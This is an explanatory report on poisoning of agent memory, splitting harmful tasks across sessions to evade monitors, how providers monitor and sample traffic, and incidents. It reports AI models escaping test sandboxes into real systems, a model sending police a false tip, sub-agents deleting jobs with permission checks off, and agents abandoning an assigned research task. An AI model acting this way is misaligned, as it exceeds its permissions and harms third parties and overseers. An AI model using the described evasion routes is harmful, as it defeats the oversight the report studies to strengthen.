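A provenance label is a note attached to a memory that shows where the memory came from. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), for example, the labels record the agent that created the memory, the channel it arrived through, a trust score and a list of later changes.

Labels help because a poisoned memory, such as "the supplier's invoices now go to this address", can read like any other fact. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, tested seven ways of cleaning a store that contained 30 poisoned entries. Each was scored from zero to one on removing the poison, keeping the useful memories and preventing the poison from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64. Programs that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. The test was small and the best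 method relied on memorywire's own labels, but the gap is very wide.

When an agent summarizes a poisoned page, the label showing where the information came from can be lost without anyone intending it, and the summary then looks like the agent's own work. *Ground Truth First* (2026) calls this laundering and describes a design by Louck that counters it by tying a memory entry's authority to its original source. No attacks succeeded against that design in Louck's tests. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cautions that such schemes still assume the source label is trustworthy.

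Expiry means that a memory lapses after a set time. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, the planted text became less effective over time on four systems. On the fifth, Letta, which includes a core memory in every session, it still worked in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Expiry would help most in a system like that, but the time has to be counted from when the original text came in, or each copy will get a new expiry date.

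Separation gives each user a memory that other users' agents cannot write to. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* suggests one store per user and read-only access for shared reference material, which the system enforces by rejecting writes. The default is read and write access, and Anthropic warns that an injection could then plant content that later sessions trust. Separation keeps planted content from reaching other users, but it does not protect the user whose agent read the malicious page.

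Rollback returns the memory to an earlier state. In Anthropic's service, a developer fetches an old version of an entry and writes it back. Rolling back a whole store to an earlier date would also discard everything useful the agent has learned since then, unless labels show which entries came from the planted instructions. Rollback also can't undo the leak of a password.

### When the user asks the agent to forget

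Most of these repairs need a history of changes to the memory, and that history holds things users wanted deleted. Suppose a woman tells a company's support agent that she is pregnant, then asks it to forget. The agent deletes the entry and can no longer see it. But in Anthropic's service, every change to a memory leaves a saved version that survives the memory's deletion, so the developer can still read what she said. Anthropic keeps these versions for 30 days and may keep the most recent ones longer.

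Anthropic designed the system to keep a memory's history after the memory is deleted, so that the audit trail stays complete. Rehberger's demonstration shows why that matters, since planted instructions could otherwise get the agent to delete the evidence.

For cases like hers, Anthropic offers redaction, which removes the content of an old version but keeps the record of who changed what and when. The developer has to request it for each version, so her privacy depends on the developer having built that step into its product. Redaction also doesn't remove copies the developer has exported, and Anthropic suggests exporting to anyone who wants a longer history. If a redacted entry later turns out to have contained the planted instruction, an investigator can see when it was written but not what it said.

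Microsoft applies the same retention rules to Copilot's memories as to email, and administrators can search for and remove them. How long a deleted memory survives therefore presumably depends on the employer's settings. In its guidance, Microsoft acknowledges that logging has to be balanced against data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. (A later section covers what the law requires.) IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, who warns that logs of how agents make decisions may become discoverable in litigation.

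Passwords make the problem worse. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, chief executive of the software company Vectorize, says he found access keys, credentials and sensitive documents in plain text in the memory of his own coding agents. Keeping old versions of the memory creates more copies of this data. Microsoft recommends keeping credentials, payment data and government identity numbers out of memory, and storing details such as health or religion only if the user explicitly provides them. Not saving this data is the easiest protection, because nobody has to delete it later.

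Deleting the history would not solve the privacy problem either. A fact about someone's health can spread into summaries just as planted instructions do, and finding every copy requires a record of which entries came from which. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites a survey that found incomplete deletion leaves content behind and named verified forgetting as an open problem. A log could keep the links between entries and drop their text sooner, which would work well for deletion but make investigation harder.

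### Blocking, asking and limiting

A defence can act when the agent saves a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts on one.

Defences that block suspicious writes to memory do well in simple tests but worse against adapted or subtler attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues refined the models' standing instructions against saving memories from outside documents, and the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved them fell from 99.8% to 1.2%. When they adapted the attack to the defence, the rate rose to 15.2%, and for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 it rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. *MemPoison* (2026) also found such defences much weaker against anything subtler than direct corruption, such as an entry that lies dormant until something triggers it.

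The refined instructions did not stop models from saving what users directly asked them to save. That test covers only some of the useful memories the instructions could block, because an agent learns many of them from documents and program output. For example, the engineer never told her agent that the login tests need a database running. The agent could have learned this from an error message, and a strict rule against saving outside text would discard it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar trade-off at retrieval, where heavier penalties on untrusted sources can exclude legitimate evidence.

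Asking the user to approve each memory would keep more of the good ones. But Ashley Zlatinov, who works on product policy at Anthropic, told a privacy webinar that when an agent asks for approval every 15 or 20 seconds, people develop "consent fatigue" and dismiss the requests as they dismiss cookie banners. Microsoft adds that agents usually write memories in the background, outside the conversation, which makes it harder to involve a person. Rehberger suggests that the assistant save a memory by itself when the user has clearly asked for it and otherwise only propose one. A user would probably refuse a proposed memory about displaying passwords, though perhaps not after many other proposals that day.

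He puts more faith in limiting what the agent can do. An assistant like Copilot has to read private data and outside documents to be useful, so he thinks a company can realistically control only where the assistant sends things. If Copilot can't contact an unknown server, a poisoned memory can't make it send a password there. This does not help against the marketers, whose planted recommendations cause harm by appearing in ordinary answers.

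Provenance labels, which record where each memory entry came from, could make it bearable for users to approve entries. The software would save what the user said without asking, and ask only when an entry from outside text would let the agent send data or spend money. Yang and colleagues leave defences to future work, so their long runs do not show how much this would help or how often it would interrupt the user.

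## Why does checking one request at a time miss long campaigns?

A customer who asks an agent to open a web page and press a button may be testing a new website, or may be running a click farm, which presses the same advertisements repeatedly so that advertisers pay for visitors who don't exist. The instruction, the screenshot and the click can be identical in both cases. Anyone who could read a week of the customer's requests would soon know which it was, because a click farm would keep going after a tester had confirmed that the buttons worked.

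The example comes from Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, an account of how Anthropic watches for misuse of agents that operate a computer. A typical per-request check gives each exchange a score for harmfulness. If every click scores close to zero, a provider that looks only at the scores has a long column of zeros and no sign of fraud. (The next section describes the summaries that Anthropic uses to get around this.)

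Checking text requests one at a time can also miss a campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes AI labs that copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. One typical prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and reason from real data, which any business might want. The sign of copying is that variations of this prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Spread evenly, that is roughly a hundred requests per account, so even someone who read an account's full history might see nothing odd.

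### One attacker in 100,000

Attackers are also rare, so even a good check produces mostly false flags. In an invented example, a provider has 100,000 accounts, one of which is hostile. An automated check catches 95% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will probably flag the attacker, along with about 1,000 innocent accounts, so about one flag in a thousand is right. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag would need about four working weeks to review them all, and would find at most one attacker.

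Catching 100% of hostile accounts instead of 95% would barely change the share of flags that are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the check could flag only about one innocent account in 100,000.

Published accuracy figures tend to hide the problem because test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of programs that spot compromised or abnormal agents from records of their behaviour. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad.

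They then ran their own detectors. One had an AUC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attacked session above a random innocent one about 88% of the time (chance would give 50%). When 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the same error rates, if one session in 100,000 were an attack, it would raise roughly 25,000 false alerts for every true one.

### Adding up weak evidence

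Now suppose the provider collects weak clues instead of relying on one strong check. Again with invented numbers, say an attacker is twice as likely as an innocent user to send a certain kind of request. The odds that the account was hostile were 1 to 99,999 before the request and are 2 to 99,999 after it, which is still very low.

Each further request of this kind doubles the odds again, if the requests are independent. Twenty of them multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million. The odds that the account is hostile are then about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, although no single request was suspicious enough to justify a closer look.

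Requests are independent if, for an account of a given type, one such request does not make the next more likely. Real requests are seldom independent. An engineer fixing a login page will ask twenty questions about login pages for the same innocent reason. If the twenty requests provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the odds rise about a thousandfold and the probability is only about 1%.

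The attacker can also spread the twenty requests evenly over four accounts. If the provider doesn't link the accounts, each has five requests and a probability near 0.03%.

| What the provider holds together | The odds rise by a factor of | Probability that the account is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 2 | 0.002% |
| Five requests, one of four unlinked accounts | 32 | 0.03% |
| Twenty requests with ten requests' worth of evidence | 1,024 | 1% |
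| Twenty independent requests | about 1 million | 91% |

Deleting records has much the same effect as splitting accounts. If the attacker sends one such request a day and the provider deletes records after a week, the provider never holds more than seven requests, and the probability stays at about 0.13%. Keeping records for thirty days would cover all twenty requests. The probability climbs steeply near the end, from 40% at sixteen requests to 57% at seventeen, so keeping records slightly longer can determine whether the provider suspects anything.

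Detecting a long campaign depends on how many related requests a provider can examine together, which depends on how long it keeps them and how well it can link accounts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least thirty days because some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests. The loss of privacy falls mostly on other users. The provider doesn't know in advance which account is hostile, so to keep the attacker's twenty requests it has to keep everyone else's too.

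More records do not always identify the attacker. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 accounts belong to professionals hired to test companies' security, and their requests look just like an attacker's. Even with unlimited records, the provider can only narrow the search to 101 accounts, each with about a 1% chance of being the attacker's. To narrow it further, the provider needs a different kind of information, such as proof that the target's owner agreed to the test.

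Real questions can be just as ambiguous. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A recreational shooter could ask all three questions, so a provider could not treat them as independent clues.

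### Tests inside one conversation

Researchers have tested monitors by splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests. The tests differ mainly in how much the monitor can read at once.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote thousands of candidate questions about dangerous biology and kept 50 that the safest models refused and weak models could not answer. They got the right answer to 1.3% of the questions when they asked GPT-5 directly, and to about half when they split the questions into pieces.

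They then tested whether Llama Guard, a small model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, could tell pieces of the refused questions from pieces of similar questions that models answer. Its AUC was 0.60, not much better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76, but that test was generous because a real provider would not know the attack beforehand.

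Chen and colleagues (2025) split harmful agent tasks into harmless-looking requests and had people check the results. They also built a lightweight monitor that reads the requests in order and judges where they are heading. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful tasks harder to recognise.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned that set into 1,165 full conversations between a user, an agent and its tools, half of them harmful. They set every monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read everything so far caught 96%.

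The monitor that read everything timed its flags worse than the one that read only the latest message. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. The first monitor's flags were well timed in only 17% of harmful conversations, compared with 33% for the second. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. A third monitor, which read everything but judged only the agent's current action, caught 94% and was well timed in 43%.

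Judging actions also helped detect agents that outsiders had hijacked with planted instructions. Chen and colleagues' monitors, which read only the user's requests and the tool results, did little better than chance on those cases, while the monitor that judged the agent's action had an AUC of 0.985.

However, a false alarm rate of one in ten harmless conversations would be far too high for a provider. If one conversation in 100,000 came from an attacker, the provider would get about 10,000 false alarms for each attacker it caught.

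### Tests across sessions and accounts

In their second test, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues took each simulated user's history of 10 to 400 requests, selected up to 30 of the most suspicious, and had a model read them together. With the larger model Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the model can reason about the requests as a group. False alarms still rose sharply when attackers hid their harmful requests among many ordinary ones.

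*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested monitors on separate agent sessions. The models themselves were worse at refusing when a task was split into pieces. Across nine models and two kinds of attack, the average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one request, 26% when the pieces came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own session. For some models, including GPT-5.4, splitting the task made no real difference.

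A monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. About 96% of its flags were correct, so almost all its errors were missed attacks. Isak and Dressman's tool, Magnet, caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. For Magnet, experts first list the parts that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model marks which parts the agent has actually produced, and the tool combines the results from all of a user's sessions. It flags the user once enough parts of any one attack are present.

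A running score for each account would need even less data, and the provider could delete the text of each request as soon as it had scored it. Isak and Dressman object that nobody can tell which harmless-looking piece matters until the other pieces turn up, perhaps weeks later, so a score given on the day comes too early. Their own tool weakens the case for keeping the text, though, because a provider could in principle fill in its checklist and delete the sessions, which reveal much more about a user. But the checklist covers only attacks that an expert has already described. When the expert adds a new one, the provider can check for it only in the old sessions it has kept.

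Giving a model more to read does not always help either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26 attacks that each ran over many sessions. The model judged each session alone, read the whole log at once, or read a ranked memory of at most 50 fragments. In the first version of the test, every attack included at least one session that looked suspicious by itself. In the second, Azarafrooz had another model reword most of those sessions.

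| What the model read | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, second version | False alarms on 14 harmless cases built to look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The whole log at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| The 50-fragment memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The whole log fitted easily within the model's limits, so the model had the evidence but missed it. The test covered only 26 attacks and one family of models, which is too few to rank the methods finely, but it suggests that picking out related fragments matters about as much as keeping them. The result is mixed for privacy, because a monitor may need to remember only 50 fragments but has to read everything to choose them.

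None of these tests covers an attacker who spreads one project over several accounts. Magnet merges sessions under a single user ID, and Isak and Dressman leave attacks from several accounts to future work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for that case. The monitor groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests never reach that step, so most users notice no delay.

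The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary agent traffic. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81% to 87% of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75%, with a false refusal rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%. Both had a false refusal rate of 1.47%, which is still about 400 in a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations.

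Linking requests by similarity helped, but less as the harmless traffic grew, and the ratio of harmless to harmful traffic at a real provider is probably far higher than 100 to 1. Unlike linking by user ID, this method doesn't require the provider to know who owns an account, but the provider does have to compare each customer's requests with those of other customers.

### When one request is enough

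A customer's software usually resends a session's whole history with each request, so even a per-request check can detect a click farm run as one long session. This makes the case for examining many requests together weaker than the click farm example suggests. Sumers and colleagues note that a single prompt and its answer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read.

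In 2026 tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all the split-up tasks that stayed inside one conversation, with a modest rate of false alarms. Six people later spent two months attacking successive versions of the grouping monitor. It flagged harmful requests more often as a conversation grew to a few thousand tokens, but additional length made no difference after that. Related activity in other sessions kept raising the rate. Much of the evidence in a single conversation may therefore appear fairly early.

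An attacker can get around a per-request check by opening a new session for each piece of a campaign. The check works best against someone who stays in one session and has no reason to open another.

Checking a single request can stop some harms before they happen, such as when a user asks outright for ransomware or for help emptying a stranger's bank account. A monitor that needs twenty requests to detect the harm has to let the first nineteen through. Pramod and colleagues point out that stolen data can't be recovered, and some of the thefts in Anthropic's reports took only a few hours. Thirty days of records are mostly useful after such a quick attack is over.

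Earlier attempts can still help a monitor catch the next one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed their monitor for tasks divided across several requests, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what it would normally refuse. The six attackers kept reusing variants of the same trick, even after switching to new user IDs.

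## How do providers monitor across sessions, and how well does it work?

A provider can check a request while the user waits for the answer, or analyse a week of requests together later. Anthropic does both. The later analysis is the one that could find a click farm. Anthropic published a design for it in February 2025, four months after releasing the tool that lets its model operate a computer.

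The company could predict some abuses of that tool, such as spam and fraud, but expected others it had not thought of. Sumers and colleagues call their method hierarchical summarisation: a model summarises each exchange with a user, then summarises the summaries.

### From one click to a verdict on the account

Suppose a click farm sends 300 requests in a week, each with 100,000 tokens of history and screenshots (these numbers are invented). That makes 30 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once.

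Each request first goes through per-request checks, which at the tool's launch looked for abuses Anthropic had foreseen, such as creating social media accounts. Pressing a button on a web page is not one of those abuses, so the requests pass.

Next, a model condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens. Each summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. At 300 tokens each, the week's summaries come to 90,000 tokens, few enough for a model to read together. The model then writes a report on the account that breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites exchanges that illustrate them. The click farm should be obvious at this stage, because hundreds of summaries describe someone clicking the same advertisements.

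The model's instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns one. The tier determines whether a person reviews the account. The reviewer reads the report first. If she agrees that it points to a violation, she opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others, in case the report rests on a few untypical ones. If the exchanges confirm the violation, Anthropic can warn the user or ban the account.

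This spares the reviewer from reading 300 requests, and it means that people never see most of what users send. The summaries are still sensitive, since a few hundred tokens about somebody's mailbox can reveal a good deal, and Anthropic restricts access to them as strictly as to the originals. (Clio, another Anthropic system, looks for broad patterns across many users and comes up in a later section.)

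### What the ratings measured

Anthropic's safety staff compared the summaries with the original exchanges, using both real traffic and the company's own test attacks. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. A summary passed if it got one of the top two grades on a four-point scale, so some that passed had minor faults.

A 96% reliability rate is enough to detect a click farm, because about 12 of the 300 summaries would be unreliable and the other 288 would still show the pattern. That rate is less reassuring when only one request in the week reveals the misuse. If the summary omits that detail, the report on the account can't include it, and the reviewer has no reason to open the original.

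The account reports were harder to grade because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues found them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but gave no figure. They also checked the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements, using precision (the share of flagged accounts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful accounts that get flagged), but published neither number.

Recall would be hard to measure in any case. To learn what the system missed, people have to read accounts that it didn't flag, which Sumers and colleagues say raises privacy concerns and is impractical at such a scale. A random sample would not help much. If one account in 100,000 is hostile, a sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts has about a 1% chance of containing even one attacker, so the provider would intrude on a thousand people's privacy and learn almost nothing about what it missed.

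Under this method, the model has instructions to flag plainly harmful use even if it isn't on the list of harms. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't include. A classifier trained only on the listed harms might well have missed them.

Excluding activity by known testers, the worst conduct Anthropic saw in those first months was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Without a recall figure, outsiders can't tell whether there was little serious misuse of a new and clumsy tool or the system missed it.

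### Later systems

Anthropic's later systems also spend more effort on fewer items at each stage. In a May 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic described real-time classifiers that block dangerous requests and more powerful classifiers that run afterward to look for attempts to get past the first ones. In August 2026, the company added a real-time classifier to its own testing environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this classifier checks for a model that tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

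That kind of check works on one action at a time. The best evidence that reviewing requests together catches real attackers comes from Anthropic's casework. The company reports attacks in which someone used a customer's stolen key against that customer, and says it caught several only by looking at many requests over time. It doesn't say how many it missed, and some known campaigns ran for weeks before anyone stopped them.

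### Joining up accounts

Monitoring across sessions depends on knowing which requests belong together. The reports that Sumers and colleagues describe typically cover one user, so the Iranian malware developer with free accounts in 16 one-person organisations would have produced 16 reports, each showing a fragment of his work. Account linking means deciding that activity under different accounts or keys comes from the same actor.

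Some signals come from data about the account, such as its payment card, network address, sign-up details and active hours. Anthropic mentioned shared payment methods and coordinated timing when describing the distillation campaigns. Other signals come from the content of requests. Saved files can help an attacker resume work after a ban, but they also make the new account easier to recognise because the attacker sends the same target list or standing instructions from each one. The grouping monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built relies on content alone.

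Anthropic assigns its GTG numbers to actors, and one actor may have many accounts. Linking accounts to one actor is separate from identifying that actor, so investigators could be sure that one group runs a dozen accounts without knowing which country it is in.

Links between sessions can be wrong. Fifty employees of one firm may share a network address and a company card for legitimate reasons, and a thief using a stolen key shares an account with its innocent owner. Links are stronger when the shared detail is rare. A shared list of forty targets is better evidence than a shared office network, which hundreds of people may use. I know of no provider that has published how often its links are wrong.

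The two kinds of signal also affect privacy differently. Zero data retention covers prompts and outputs, so a provider could still link two accounts under it by their payment card but would have no text to read. Linking accounts by content means comparing one customer's requests with another's.

OpenAI and Google also link accounts, as their published cases show. Their threat reports focus on what the attackers did and don't describe a monitoring pipeline in as much detail as Sumers and colleagues do.

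### How much of the traffic a monitor reads

Every few months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The August 2026 report gives unusually precise figures on how the company monitors the agents its staff use and test. The security blog ai.rud.is lists these figures in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two Claude models analyse the traffic offline. One reads only what the agent produced, and the other also reads the prompt.

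| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Answers with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic that shows signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
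| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further automated stage removes false alarms, and about 50 records of agents' work reach the company's researchers each week.

Roughly half of the text from agent software passes through the second monitor at some point, although it samples no more than a quarter of any category. This is probably because each request repeats the history before it, so one sampled request from late in a session includes most of the session.

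Sampling therefore loses little when an agent stays in one session, but a lot across sessions. The invented attacker from the previous section made twenty weakly suspicious requests, which together raised the probability that his account was hostile to 91%. If he sent each request in its own session and the monitor sampled a quarter of the sessions, it would catch about five requests, which would raise the probability to only 0.03%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it would miss all twenty 96% of the time.

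These rates are for Anthropic's internal traffic, where the monitors mainly look for agents that misbehave on their own. The rates don't show how much customer traffic the company analyses. Anthropic reads only part of its internal traffic, even though it has no customer's privacy to consider there.

Someone from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The public report omits the details of the system's known gaps.

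Some agents were not monitored. One employee, whose AI use left no logs, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without logs.

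### Eleven months without flags

The same risk report describes a case in which traffic was recorded but not flagged. Anthropic pays outside firms for contractors who talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses this work for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The outside firms had vetted these people, but many of the firms could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

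The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Nothing that should have raised an alarm reached a reviewer, and the empty queue looked the same as it would have in a year with nothing to flag.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message people had sent during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which use the same platforms, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the contractors' transcripts, picked at random. They found a few conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

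The result is fairly reassuring, and Anthropic could get it only because it had kept the unread transcripts and could return to them a year later with a question nobody had known to ask. But people checked only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the review does not measure what the model missed. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were too short to help anyone build a weapon. I find this more persuasive than the number of flags because it doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy.

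The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low, because its report that month had not considered the contractor platforms. It also says that finding this gap makes it more likely that others exist.

Monitoring did not reveal a second failure on the same platforms either. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic then shut it down within 90 minutes.

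### Test runs that reached the real internet

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computers. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

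The search began on 23 July and had turned up all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had sat unnoticed in Anthropic's files for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

That search was fast, but it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed the omission and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. First, a simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

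Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed its tests by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, all the incidents happened in the category that the second monitor sampled at 0.2%. The low sampling rate alone may not explain why nobody noticed. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the monitor sampled requests individually, it had about a 63% chance of reading at least one from a run of 500. It may have read requests from before anything went wrong, or read the relevant ones and treated them as part of the ordinary hacking exercise that the run was supposed to be.

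The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses the episode against the company's wider safety case. He paraphrases Anthropic as arguing that it would notice if its models began to behave badly because it monitors its logs. He replies that the company did not notice these incidents until a rival's disclosure prompted a search, and asks, "are you sure you would notice?" He overstates the scale, because 141,006 is the number of runs in which a model could have had internet access, and far fewer did any harm. But his main point holds, and the fourth incident strengthens it, because even a deliberate search missed that incident the first time.

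Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught them, and the classifiers in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. New offline monitors that read a model's reasoning caught two but missed the one that worries Anthropic most, because the model's mistaken reasoning misled them. Anthropic calls this miss concerning and is working to make its offline monitoring more robust to such reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

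### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's review started with tests that were meant to be offline and later expanded to include the company's own use of Claude and tests that use real websites, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese trade report.

This turned up milder cases, which Anthropic published in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report sorts them into four kinds, including models submitting real forms and models reaching data behind a fee. In one, a model couldn't open its practice copy of a government form, so it filled in and submitted the real one. Anthropic judges that all the cases had minimal real-world effect.

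The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it landed on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model submitted a tip written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near a certain street. The page did not describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone.

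Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip. It was in the website's records, marked as spam, and had never reached an investigator. So a spam filter or a moderator on the police side had dealt with the tip correctly from a single message, while Anthropic, which had a full transcript of the session, took ten weeks.

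Catching the tip did not require linking sessions or accounts, because a single request contained the whole problem. The same is broadly true of the break-ins, each of which was visible in the transcript of one run. We can therefore learn little from these incidents about how well cross-session monitoring works against a patient attacker. They do test whether anyone reads the records in time, which cross-session monitoring also requires.

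### How long the records waited

| What happened | When it began | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor traffic ran without biological filters | May 2025 | April 2026 | About eleven months |
| A model broke into real systems during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months |
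| A model sent the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

If Anthropic had deleted these records after thirty days, the minimum it now sets for its most capable models, it would have lost the evidence of the January and April break-ins and the false tip before it looked. Only the last month of the contractor traffic would have been left. This is as much a reason to read records sooner as to keep them longer. Anthropic could keep its test runs for as long as it liked because the data was mostly its own. With customers' records, every extra month exposes other people's code and mail, whether or not anyone is checking them for misuse.

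Reading sooner is hard because the last step needs people. Anthropic automatically reviews the environments in which it trains its models, and by the spring of 2026 those reviews were flagging problems faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use. The company has since tightened the rules for dismissing a flag.

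OpenAI had a similar failure. A team there saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, nearly two months before the disclosure, but did not pass on how significant this was. Rep. Casar's office cited OpenAI's own report on the incident in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, and asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had likewise seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic has said that it and Irregular could have reviewed their transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

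People also tend to watch the wrong thing. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), describes an experiment from the August report in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. Their task was to find training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and wrote that in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores stayed normal, and only after three days did someone who thought progress was slow open the notebook. The agents had hidden nothing, and anyone who read the notebook would have understood at once.

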